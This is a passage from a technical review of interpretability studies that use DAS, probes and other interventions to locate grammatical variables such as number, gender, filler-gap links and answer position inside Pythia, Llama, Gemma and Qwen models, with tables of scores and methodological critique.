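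Different models have different state spaces, so cosine similarity cannot compare their axes. Schiffman instead compared the coordinates of the same prompts along each model's axis. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 for pairs that cross model families. Much of this correlation is automatic, since any two axes that separate singular from plural prompts will correlate. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the part explained by the grammatical number of the subject and the distractor, so prompts that lean more strongly towards a plural verb in one model also tend to do so in another. A later section covers how far such findings extend to other model sizes and to fifteen languages.

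### What the distractors rule out

If a search uses only the pair "The author is" and "The authors are", the direction it finds might equally represent the number of the subject, the number of the most recent noun, or whether the text contains any plural noun. Swapping a variable's value between two sentences can change the verb only if that value differs between them, so we can work out which pairs rule out which variables.

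| Variable that the direction might hold | The author / The authors | The author / authors near the senator | The author / authors near the senators | The author near the senators / The authors near the senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| Number of the nearest noun | differs | same | same | differs, in the opposite direction |
| Whether any noun is plural | differs | differs | same | same |
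| Number of the first noun | differs | differs | differs | differs |

In all three subject–verb tasks that Arora and colleagues use, the distractor stays the same within each pair, as in the third and fourth columns. High scores on these tasks therefore rule out a variable that tracks the number of the nearest noun. They rule out one that tracks whether any noun is plural only to the extent that the distractors are plural, which is a reason to control the mix of singular and plural distractors. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of Pythia models, adapts the templates from these tasks so that its 400 training pairs balance singular and plural subjects and distractors. It then tests the circuits found on these pairs on relative clauses and on sentences with no distractor. The sentences with no distractor show whether a model handles the easy case with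 the same parts of the network.

The main prompts of Schiffman follow the last column, so the distractor's number is always the opposite of the subject's, and an axis for either noun would separate the prompts equally well. Keeping only the axis helps distinguish the two, because an axis for the nearest noun would make the model write "The author near the senators are". Schiffman also compared the methods on prompts where the two numbers vary independently. The ACE axis again passed both the keeping and removal tests, while the unembedding direction and the first principal component each failed at least one, though the threshold for removal was a lenient 0.75.

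The subject is the first noun in every sentence in the table, so these pairs can't separate the two. A model that tracked the number of the first noun without using syntax would pass all of Arora and colleagues' tests. Some of Schiffman's prompts begin with a phrase such as "In this ancient kingdom", which puts a singular noun before a subject that may be plural, but the published scores pool these prompts with the others. Pairs like "Near the senators, the author is" and "Near the senators, the authors are" would directly test whether a model uses the subject or the first noun, since the first noun is plural in both and the subject's number changes.

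## Gender of pronouns and nouns

Gender resembles number in that "he" and "she" depend on an earlier word, much as "is" and "are" do. But "gender" can refer to three different variables:

- **The gender a name suggests.** After "Jane walked because", a model expects "she". The sentence does not state Jane's gender, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about people called Jane.
- **The pronoun a text has given someone.** If a text says "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day", the technician should stay "they", whatever pronoun the model associates with technicians.
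- **The class of a noun.** In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine. The class determines the form of articles and adjectives, and tables are not female in any other sense.

### From a name to a pronoun

The one task that Arora and colleagues wrote from scratch for their benchmark is about names:

- John walked because → he
- Jane walked because → she

Pythia-6.9B predicts the correct pronoun in 99 per cent of cases. Swapping a single DAS direction in this model gives a log odds-ratio of 4.18, which means it multiplies the odds in favour of the other pronoun by about 65. Swapping the whole state gives 3.81, and swapping a random direction gives 0.01. In the Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more, the DAS log odds-ratio lies between 3.62 and 5.64, with no steady trend across model sizes.

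High scores on this measure mean that one direction works at some position in most layers, but the position has to change from the early layers to the late ones. Before the first layer, only the name can hold the gender, and after the last layer, only the state at "because" can affect the next word.

On gender, DAS has a selectivity of 3.15, which is three quarters of its raw score, compared with only a quarter on average across all 29 tasks. So most of its effect on gender does not come from its ability to attach arbitrary words to the two classes. After correcting for this ability, the linear probe still does at least as well as DAS, with a selectivity of 4.08 and a raw score of 3.58.

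Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran a similar search on the same model with *pyvene*, a software library for interventions. A linear probe predicted the gender with 100 per cent accuracy at almost every layer and token position, but a one-dimensional DAS swap worked at fewer of them.

### What else a name carries

"John" and "Jane" are different words, not two forms of one word like "author" and "authors", and no rule of English grammar connects either name to a pronoun. The names also differ in frequency, spelling, and the age and nationality they suggest. Averaging over many names cancels these differences only if they are unrelated to gender.

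The difference of means reached about 70 per cent of the DAS score on subject–verb agreement, but on names it scores 1.37, a third of the DAS score. This may be because much of the average difference between male and female names has no effect on the pronoun. DAS avoids this by training on the output, but it can still use any property that separates the names in its training set.

Wu and colleagues used 47 typically male names and only 10 typically female ones. If the female names were also rarer in the model's training text, a direction for rare names could be mistaken for a direction for gender. The imbalance can also raise the baseline. If both names in a pair were drawn uniformly at random from the list, 71 per cent of pairs would take the same pronoun, and a swap that changed nothing would succeed on all of them.

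Gender stereotypes are hard to separate from gender itself. A model learns to associate "nurse" with "she" the same way it learns to associate "Jane" with "she", by seeing the words together, so it may well use one direction for both. Testing a direction learned from names on "the nurse" and "the engineer" would show whether it also captures stereotypes. Testing it on "the aunt" and "the uncle", which are gendered by definition, would show whether it extends beyond names at all.

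### A pronoun the text has already given

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues studied whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has introduced for someone. One of their texts refers to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and ends with a sentence about the technician with the pronoun left blank.

They tested three hypotheses about how a model fills the blank:

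- **Group binding:** it retrieves the pronoun bound to the technician, "they", which is correct.
- **Recency:** it repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
- **Stereotype:** it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, "he".

Trinley and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The prompt listed "he", "she" and "they" in random order, and the model's answer was the most likely of the three. They searched every second layer, swapping the state at the last token of the prompt. Each of their three datasets has 14,400 pairs in which one hypothesis predicts a different answer from the other two. In their examples, the base text calls the technician "they", and the source text mentions only the technician.

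| Technician in the source | Customer in the base | Group binding predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | she | she | **he** |
| he | she | he | **she** | he |
| she | he | **she** | he | he |

The next table gives the IIA for each hypothesis on the pairs where it stands alone, shown in bold above.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
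| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms exist as causal subspaces in the models. They do not report how many dimensions the learned boundaries selected, so these subspaces could be small or take up much of the state.

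The scores are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. If the datasets follow the examples, recency always predicts the customer's pronoun, which is already in the base text. A model that tends to repeat the latest pronoun would give that answer without any swap, and the study reports no score for an empty swap. Group binding in the third row is the cleanest test because "she" appears only in the source.

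Even there, the search may be too powerful. On those same pairs, Qwen's IIA was 0.93 when the search trained for the group-binding answer, 0.95 for the recency answer and 1.00 for the stereotype answer. If a search can produce either "she" or "he" from the same pair, its success does not show which one the model would normally compute. A control task would help, but the study does not include one.

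Trinley and colleagues defined the stereotype variable by asking each model, without any context, for a pronoun for each of 60 occupations. OLMo 2 1B chose "he" for all 60, including nurse and secretary, and OLMo 2 7B chose "she" for 55. Because the variable is nearly constant in both models, a swap can reveal little about it.

To check whether the three subspaces differ, the researchers applied each one to the other datasets without retraining. The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two. In Gemma, for example, it scored 0.99 on the pairs that isolate recency and 0.00 on those that isolate stereotype. The subspaces for group binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together. Both hypotheses link the pronoun to the occupation, so the model may use the same route for both.

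### Where the pronoun gets lost

Adding one sentence about another person makes the models much less accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct pronouns, and its last three columns break down the results with another person by the correct answer.

| Model | Technician only | Another person mentioned | "He" | "She" | "They" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 97.0 |
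| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 98.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 88.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4 | 43.2 | 90.5 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

The breakdown suggests a fourth hypothesis, that a model defaults to one pronoun when it fails to track the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B is almost always right when the answer is "they" and no better than chance when it is "he" or "she". Stereotypes cannot explain this, because without context the same model chose "they" for only 6 of the 60 occupations. OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B seem to default to "he" in the same way.

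Trinley and colleagues also combined their three mechanisms in a formula like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for boxes, and fitted it to ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each mechanism adds weight to the pronoun it predicts:

score of pronoun a = w_G · 1{a = g} + w_R[r] · 1{a = r} + w_S[s] · 1{a = s}

Here g, r and s are the pronouns predicted by group binding, recency and stereotype. The formula matched the models' probabilities after whole-state swaps with a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. This overstates the result because even a poor guess can score well when there are only three options. For example, a guess of one third each has a similarity of about 0.95 to a model that gives the pronouns 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

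Dropping group binding from the formula lowered the similarity by at most 0.024, and in one model raised it by 0.022. The paper takes this to mean that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. But those two mechanisms have three weights each, one per pronoun, while group binding has only one. The extra weights can account for a general preference for "he" or "they", so the comparison favours recency and stereotype.

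Their experiments on attention heads give more direct evidence that a model can have the right pronoun available and still answer wrongly. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off one head that copied the other person's pronoun raised accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent on 50 held-out texts.

### Masculine and feminine nouns

In Spanish and French, even nouns for inanimate things, such as "mesa" (table), have a grammatical gender, so a direction for grammatical gender need not have anything to do with people. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings*, looked for such a direction using almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language. They put each noun into ten neutral template sentences and took its state from the last layer of four models similar to BERT: two multilingual models, one Spanish model and one French model.

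Their best method was the difference of means between masculine and feminine nouns. To test a direction, they removed it from the stored states and measured what happened to two gaps:

- The gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, which should disappear.
- The gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress), which should mostly remain, because these words also describe men and women.

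In their final formulas, Xiao and Li measure the gap between inanimate nouns and the gap between occupation pairs along an axis running from words about men to words about women. This axis must be separate from the removed direction, because removal sets every word's coordinate along that direction to zero, and both gaps would vanish if measured there. Removing directions found from the template sentences closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap between inanimate nouns and left 76 to 92 per cent of the gap between occupation pairs. So an axis meant to capture social gender also picks up grammar in these languages, and much of the grammatical part can be removed separately.

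Xiao and Li also conclude that template sentences give better directions than natural sentences from Wikipedia. However, the templates had the better combined score in only three of the six model-language pairs.

All of this is evidence about where gender lies in the state. Xiao and Li edited stored vectors and did not run the models onward to see whether "mesa" would now take a masculine adjective, and they leave causal interventions to future work. A brief search of the literature found no study that swaps a noun's gender along a learned direction and checks the model's next word. Related work covers parts of the question:

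- Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, changed gender and number in real Spanish sentences and measured the effect on the states of three multilingual models. They intervened on the input, not on the state.
- *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (2024) examines gender agreement with newly introduced nouns, but only through the models' output.
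- *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does intervene on gender agreement in several languages, including French and Italian, but its pairs contrast names such as "Pierre" and "Marie".

A noun's gender is hard to separate from its meaning, partly because nouns like the Spanish "mesa" ("table") have no masculine form, so two nouns of different gender usually differ in meaning too. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023), a study of word use in five languages, treats meaning as a possible confounder because it may affect both a noun's gender and the adjectives people choose for it.

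The article is another complication. In "La mesa es", the word "la" already shows that the noun is feminine, so a swap at "mesa" alone could fail because a second clue remains, as it did in BERT when another verb revealed the subject's number. A pair with "su" ("his", "her" or "their"), which has the same form for both genders, would avoid this:

- Su mesa es → roja (red, feminine)
- Su libro es → rojo (red, masculine)

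If a direction encodes grammatical gender, replacing its value at "mesa" with its value at a masculine noun should change "roja" to "rojo". The model's answer about what the object is used for should still fit a table, which would show that the direction carries gender and not the identity of the noun. RAVEL makes the same kind of check for facts about a city.

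## Questions, gaps and words like "any"

Agreement passes a property of one word on to another. In some other dependencies, an early word changes what the rest of the sentence may contain. Questions are the best-known example:

- I know that the man liked → him
- I know who the man liked → .

"Liked" needs an object. In the second sentence "who" is that object, so the place after "liked" stays empty. Linguists call "who" the *filler*, the empty place the *gap*, and the link between them a *filler-gap dependency*.

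The second example concerns words such as "any" and "ever", which linguists call *negative polarity items*. They need a suitable context, such as a negation:

- The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → some
- No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any

### The path from "No" to "any"

Arora and colleagues mapped both dependencies in the fully trained Pythia-1B with the same layer-by-layer DAS search that they used for agreement. The places where a swap changes "some" to "any" form a path from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to the "has" before "shown" in the middle layers, and to "shown" in the later layers, where the model uses the negation to predict "any". Information also passes through intermediate words in the gap task. In "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", it moves from "who" through "the" and "forged" to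 the last word. These intermediate steps develop during training, which a later section covers.

The size of the DAS effect on "any" is less reliable than its location. Pythia-14M, the smallest model, gave the right word the higher probability in only 56 per cent of cases, where guessing gives 50. Yet the DAS swap had a log odds-ratio of 5.62, compared with 0.68 for swapping the whole state. In Pythia-31M, which was right in 84 per cent of cases, DAS scored 5.16, but its selectivity was only 0.66, so most of that effect came from the search's ability to produce arbitrary answers. The path in Pythia-1B has better support, because linear probes, which are not trained on the model's output, largely agreed with DAS about which positions matter at each layer.

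Many contexts besides "no" allow "any", including "if the guest eats any", "Has the actor sold any" and "the fastest kid that had liked any". These contexts might share a variable for a logical property, which is that a statement about a general kind also holds for narrower kinds. For example, if no student ate fruit, then no student ate apples. Many of the contexts have this property, but questions do not. Earlier work on a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, suggested that the network used this property for all of these contexts.

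Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found no such unity in Pythia-1B. They compared eight contexts by swapping the whole output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time, without learning any directions. The important components differed between contexts. After "No", for example, some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers than in the other contexts. The path that Arora and colleagues found may therefore apply to few contexts other than "No".

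### Seven constructions with a gap

The result for gaps was different. According to many linguistic theories, questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share one underlying structure. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether a direction learned on some of these constructions also works on the others. The last column below shows how often each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

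| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him | 308 (both embedded types) |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → . | I wonder if the man liked → him | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him | 504 |
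| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy | 6 |

Each construction also has a version about things ("I know what the man built") and a version with two clauses ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked"). The main experiments use Pythia-1.4B, and repeating them on the 2.8B and 6.9B models gave similar results.

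Boguraev and colleagues learned one direction per layer and position from 200 sentences and their partners, then tested each direction on 400 others. At each position they kept the log odds-ratio of the best layer. They used two control tasks to measure how far any direction would transfer. One was subject–verb agreement, and the other contrasted verbs that take no object with verbs that take one, as in "Last night some man ran" (followed by ".") and "Yesterday that boy liked" (followed by "him").

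In the first experiment, they trained the directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. At every position in the single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the unseen construction than on either control. This held even when the training sentences were about people and the test sentences about things, or the reverse.

Boguraev and colleagues then used regressions to separate the effect of training on the test construction from the effect of matching its *animacy* (person or thing). They coded "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, so the gain from a match is twice the fitted coefficient. The gains below are in log odds-ratio units.

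| Position | Average score | Gain if the construction was in training | Gain if animacy matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 1.93 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
| "the" | 2.70 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Noun ("man") | 1.87 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Verb ("liked") | 9.06 | 0.52 (not significant) | 4.26 |

At the verb, matching animacy helped far more than training on the same construction, which hardly helped. Grammatical theory does not predict this, since "who" and "what" leave the same kind of gap. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to an effect in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words repeat. The answers may also contribute, because animacy decides whether the sentence without a gap continues with "him" or "it". A direction trained on examples with people could work partly by making "him" less likely, which would not help where the alternative is "it".

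### Sources and sinks

In the second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time and tested on all of them, which gave a matrix with training constructions as rows and test constructions as columns. They divided each score by the score on its training construction, then treated the matrix as a network in which an arrow from A to B means that a direction learned on A works on B. They counted the arrows leaving and entering each construction as they gradually raised the minimum strength for an arrow to count. A *source* has many strong outgoing arrows, and a *sink* has many strong incoming ones.

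Rare constructions tended to be sinks, and frequent ones tended, more weakly, to be sources. For instance, transfer into pseudo-clefts was particularly strong at the position of "the". Boguraev and colleagues propose that frequent constructions occur often enough in training for a model to develop a robust mechanism for them, which it then reuses for rare constructions.

Two constructions break the pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent but transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization is among the rarest but received little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to differences from the other constructions. Topicalization puts a full noun phrase at the front, where most of the others have a question word, and relative clauses are the only type that sits inside a noun phrase. Their regressions support a role for similarity, since transfer was stronger between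 constructions that sit under the same kind of phrase. Still, seven constructions provide little evidence for a trend with two exceptions, especially when two of the seven share a single frequency count.

A smaller model showed the opposite of the predicted asymmetry. *Filling in the Mechanisms* used a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words of the kind of text children encounter. A direction learned on topicalization scored 7.82 on direct questions, while one learned on direct questions scored 6.21 on topicalization. Directions tested on the same construction they were learned on scored 10.56 for questions and 9.79 for topicalization. Most of the effect therefore transferred both ways, but more of it transferred from topicalization, the rarer construction. The asymmetry disappeared in versions of the model with more training. Frequency may matter, but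 these results do not establish that it determines which construction transfers better to the other.

### Where a gap is not allowed

A filler's gap cannot appear just anywhere in a sentence. "I know what she hates art and loves" is hard to accept, although its meaning is clear. Linguists call a phrase a *syntactic island* if it cannot contain the gap for a filler outside it. The island in this example is the pair of verb phrases joined by "and", but not every such pair is an island. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine.

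Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied what happens to the filler-gap direction in these sentences. They used questions from an earlier experiment in which 442 people rated questions with 46 verb pairs from 1 to 7, with about 20 people rating each pair. They converted 33 of the questions into embedded questions and computed a licensing score for each, which measures how far replacing "that" with "what" shifts a model's odds, on a logarithmic scale, from a continuation such as "it" towards a full stop. The table gives examples.

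| Verb phrases after "I know what she" | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between the licensing score and the human ratings was between 0.54 and 0.80.

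For the subspace search, Boguraev and Mahowald used the three models in the table. They learned directions on ordinary questions, using sentence pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got the", and applied these directions to the 33 verb pairs. They trained each direction from five random starting points. For each direction, they also trained a control on the same sentence pairs with the answers swapped, and subtracted the control's log odds-ratio from the direction's.

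The ordinary direction worked on the verb pairs too, but its effect weakened as the licensing score fell. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their usual filler-gap mechanism in these sentences and block it to varying degrees.

A weaker effect does not by itself show blocking. If the model barely expects a gap at the end of "I saw what she baked cookies and won", the state there will differ little from the state in the "that" version, so swapping them will have little effect. Swapping the state at "what" is a stricter test, because the model attends only to earlier tokens and the state there is the same whatever verbs follow. If that swap works before "went back and got" but fails before "baked cookies and won", the difference must come from later processing.

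Boguraev and Mahowald also searched directly for a direction that turns an island into an acceptable sentence. They used eight verb pairs that were clearly acceptable and eight that were clearly unacceptable, training on six of each and testing on the other two of each. They always swapped from an acceptable source into an unacceptable base, because the unacceptable sentences have no grammatical continuation to serve as a target. The directions worked on the held-out pairs. The 33 verb pairs also lay along them roughly in order of their licensing scores, although the search used only extreme cases.

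It is less clear what these directions encode. They already had some effect at the first verb, before the sentence reaches "and". A simple classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase, with no language model's state, sorted all 16 pairs correctly. The acceptable sentences mostly begin with phrases such as "woke up", and the unacceptable ones with a verb and its object, such as "baked cookies". The directions may therefore encode whether the first verb has an object, a possibility that Boguraev and Mahowald say they cannot rule out.

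To explore the question, they projected 100,000 short pieces of text from old books onto the GPT-2 direction at "and". At the acceptable end, "and" tended to join successive events, as in "look up and see", while at the other end it joined things, as in "books and papers". They suggest that the model represents two senses of "and", but this hypothesis still needs a causal test.

### A waiting filler or a broader cue

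Transfer between constructions shows that the constructions share something, but it need not be the variable "a filler is waiting for its gap". In all seven constructions, the sentence without a gap continues with an object and the sentence with a gap does not, so a direction that encoded only "no object comes next" would transfer between all of them. The two control tasks help to separate such cues, because each cue would produce a different pattern of results.

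| What the direction might hold | Transfer to other gap constructions | To verbs without an object | To subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full stop comes next | to some | yes | no |
| No object comes next | yes | yes | no |
| An earlier word constrains the next one | yes | no | yes |
| The object is missing because it came earlier | yes | no | no |
| Observed | yes | little | little |

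Only the fourth cue fits all the results. The evidence against the first two is weaker than it looks, because the control with "ran" and "liked" is informative only at the verb. The words before the verb differ in ways that don't affect the answer, so no direction could have an effect there.

Results on two-clause sentences are evidence against a single direction that stays active from the filler to the gap. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the gap comes after "liked", so such a direction should work at every word from "who" to "liked". Directions learned on single-clause sentences worked from "who" to "nurse", lost most of their effect at "said" and the next few words, and recovered by "liked". Boguraev and colleagues point out that verbs like "said" did not occur in the single-clause training sentences, which may explain the drop. Another explanation is that the direction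 learned at the verb encodes that the verb's object is missing, which is true at "liked" but not at "said".

Kumon and Yanaka found that the same three attention heads in Pythia-1B, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information to the last word in all seven gap constructions. Strengthening these heads' outputs improved the model's judgements of grammaticality on most types of gap sentence where there was room for improvement. It also improved judgements about islands, negative polarity items such as "any", and subject–verb agreement across an intervening noun. The heads therefore seem to serve long-distance grammatical links more generally. This is compatible with the weak transfer to agreement, since one head can carry several kinds of information along different directions.

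Their other result does more to weaken the case for a shared subspace. They trained one-dimensional DAS directions on all constructions but one and tested them on the one left out, first with familiar words and then with new words in a new sentence template. The directions failed the second test, while swapping whole components gave consistent results on both. Nearly every construction in the examples that Boguraev and colleagues give contains "the man liked", so some of the transfer they found may depend on shared words and sentence frames.

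In all seven constructions, the gap is also an object at the end of the clause. A sentence like "I know who liked the man" would help separate the remaining possibilities. The gap comes before "liked", so by the end of the sentence, a direction that tracks a filler still without a gap should be inactive, while a direction that only tracks the presence of "who" should still be active.

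## The same variable across model families, sizes and languages

Most of the searches for gaps, and all of those for "any", used Pythia models and English sentences. When someone asks whether such a finding holds in other models, they may mean any of three things:

- **Presence:** a new search in each model finds a subspace that works.
- **Depth:** the subspaces sit in similar places, for example about halfway through the layers.
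- **Transfer:** a subspace learned in one setting works in another without a new search.

Researchers can test transfer directly only within a single model, because each model has its own coordinates. The state of Pythia-14M has 128 numbers and that of Pythia-31M has 256, so a direction from one does not fit into the other. Even models with states of the same length can represent the same variable in different directions. If we rotated a model's whole state and had every layer undo the rotation before reading it, the model would give the same outputs, but its plural direction would change. Schiffman therefore compared the agreement axes of six models using the prompts' coordinates along each axis, rather than comparing the axes directly.

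### Nine sizes of one model

The Pythia models are well suited to comparing sizes because their developers trained them all on the same data in the same order. Arora and colleagues ran their 29 tasks on nine of the models, doing new searches in each. The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Pythia model | Accuracy | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference of means selectivity |
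|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 74% | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 77% | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 82% | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 86% | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 86% | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
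| 2.8B | 88% | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The log odds-ratio for DAS rises to 10.74 in the 1B model and then levels off. Accuracy follows a similar curve. Part of the rise probably reflects the models' growing confidence, since reversing a model's preference changes the odds more when it gives "is" a hundred times the probability of "are" than when it gives it twice the probability. The log odds-ratio for swapping the whole state also grows, from 1.40 in the smallest model to 4.20 in the largest.

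DAS does less well when measured by selectivity, which peaks at 3.96 in the 410M model and falls to 2.48 in the 6.9B model. Its selectivity is a quarter of its raw score in the 6.9B model, compared with almost half in the 14M model. The probe is more selective than DAS in models of 160M and larger, and so is the difference of means in models of 1.4B and larger. One likely reason for the drop in DAS's selectivity is that larger models have longer states, which give the search more numbers to adjust, while the training set stays at 400 examples.

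These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows four tasks in the two smallest models.

| Task | 14M: accuracy | DAS | Whole state | 31M: accuracy | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard / guards behind the managers → is / are | 77% | 3.47 | 3.28 | 77% | 3.62 | 3.31 |
| John / Jane walked because → he / she | 58% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 85% | 2.50 | 2.04 |
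| I know that / what the uncle grabbed → him / . | 80% | 5.72 | 2.54 | 78% | 8.87 | 4.14 |
| The / No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has → never / ever | 38% | 5.50 | 0.10 | 84% | 6.09 | 2.15 |

Subject number has about the same effect in both models. The gender of a name is barely detectable in the 14M model, which performs close to chance on that task, but is clearly present in the 31M model.

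The last row has the same problem as "any". DAS scores almost as high in the 14M model as in the 31M model, even though the 14M model does worse than chance on "ever" and the 31M model has learned the task. Selectivity does not separate the two models well either (1.13 and 1.45). Accuracy and the whole-state swap do, so anyone comparing DAS scores across sizes should look at both.

Outside Pythia, size had no consistent effect: Feng and Steinhardt's binding interventions worked better in larger models, but the metaphor subspace did not.

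### The position of the right answer

Pythia is one family, trained on one dataset. Mueller and colleagues compared model families in their benchmark, MIB. Its most successful case is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. One question says that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). They hypothesise that the model uses two variables, first finding the correct option's position, which is fourth, and then using that position to look up the letter, D.

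To separate the two variables, they use sources in which both the position and the letters differ. Suppose the right option in the source is the second one, labeled K. If the swap moves the position, the model should answer "B", the second letter in the base. If it moves the letter, the model should answer "K".

They ran DAS with 16 dimensions for the position, in three models from different families. Muratore and Mathis later ran their own method, PSI, with the same number of dimensions and added a random subspace for comparison. The table gives the best-layer accuracy in per cent, with the average over layers in brackets. The science questions come from grade-school exams.

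| Questions and model | DAS | PSI | Whole state | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma-2-2B | 93 (77) | 92 (76) | 77 (44) | 33 (33) |
| Colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 91 (77) | 91 (80) | 68 (46) | 33 (33) |
| Colours, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 (78) | 100 (75) | 99 (49) | 33 (33) |
| Science, Gemma-2-2B | 88 (76) | 89 (71) | 74 (43) | 33 (33) |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (74) | 92 (80) | 72 (47) | 33 (33) |

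The test has three kinds of pair: those that differ in position, in letters, or in both. An intervention that does nothing scores 33 because it is right only on the pairs that differ in letters alone, where the position variable has the same value in both prompts and the answer should not change.

The position is therefore present in all three families. The hardest test is the pairs where position and letter predict different answers, which Muratore and Mathis report separately for Gemma at layer 17. On these 44 pairs, a DAS swap gave the letter that position predicts in 77.3 per cent of cases and the source's own letter in 5.3 per cent. Copying the whole state gave these letters in 45.5 and 13.6 per cent of cases respectively. DAS separates position from letter fairly well in this model, though not perfectly.

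The scores for the letter itself are higher, at 94 to 100 per cent in the best layer, but they are weaker evidence. The subspace had half the dimensions of the state, and swapping the whole state at the last token of the last layer is bound to copy the answer. The averages over layers are more informative, at 86 to 95 per cent for DAS and 35 to 77 per cent for the whole state.

The depth at which swaps work best also replicates roughly across models. In Muratore and Mathis's profiles for the multiple-choice tasks, swaps in early layers work best at the token of the correct letter and swaps in late layers work best at the last token of the prompt, so the information moves in the same order in each model. The exact depth can differ, though. In Li and colleagues' metaphor study, the best layer for a whole-state swap was about a third of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and halfway through Qwen 2.5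 7B.

### One subspace, new answer labels

Muratore and Mathis also tested whether the layer 17 subspaces for the position in Gemma-2-2B transfer to new labels. They trained each subspace on prompts with capital letters as labels, froze it, and then relabelled the options with lowercase letters or digits. The model should answer with the base's label at the source's position.

- With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned subspace succeeded in all 150 pairs. So did copying the whole state, which makes this an easy test.
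- With digits in the source and capital letters in the base, the swap succeeded in 92.4 to 95.8 per cent of pairs.
- With capital letters in the source and digits in the base, it succeeded in only 45.3 to 49.3 per cent, where doing nothing gives about 33.

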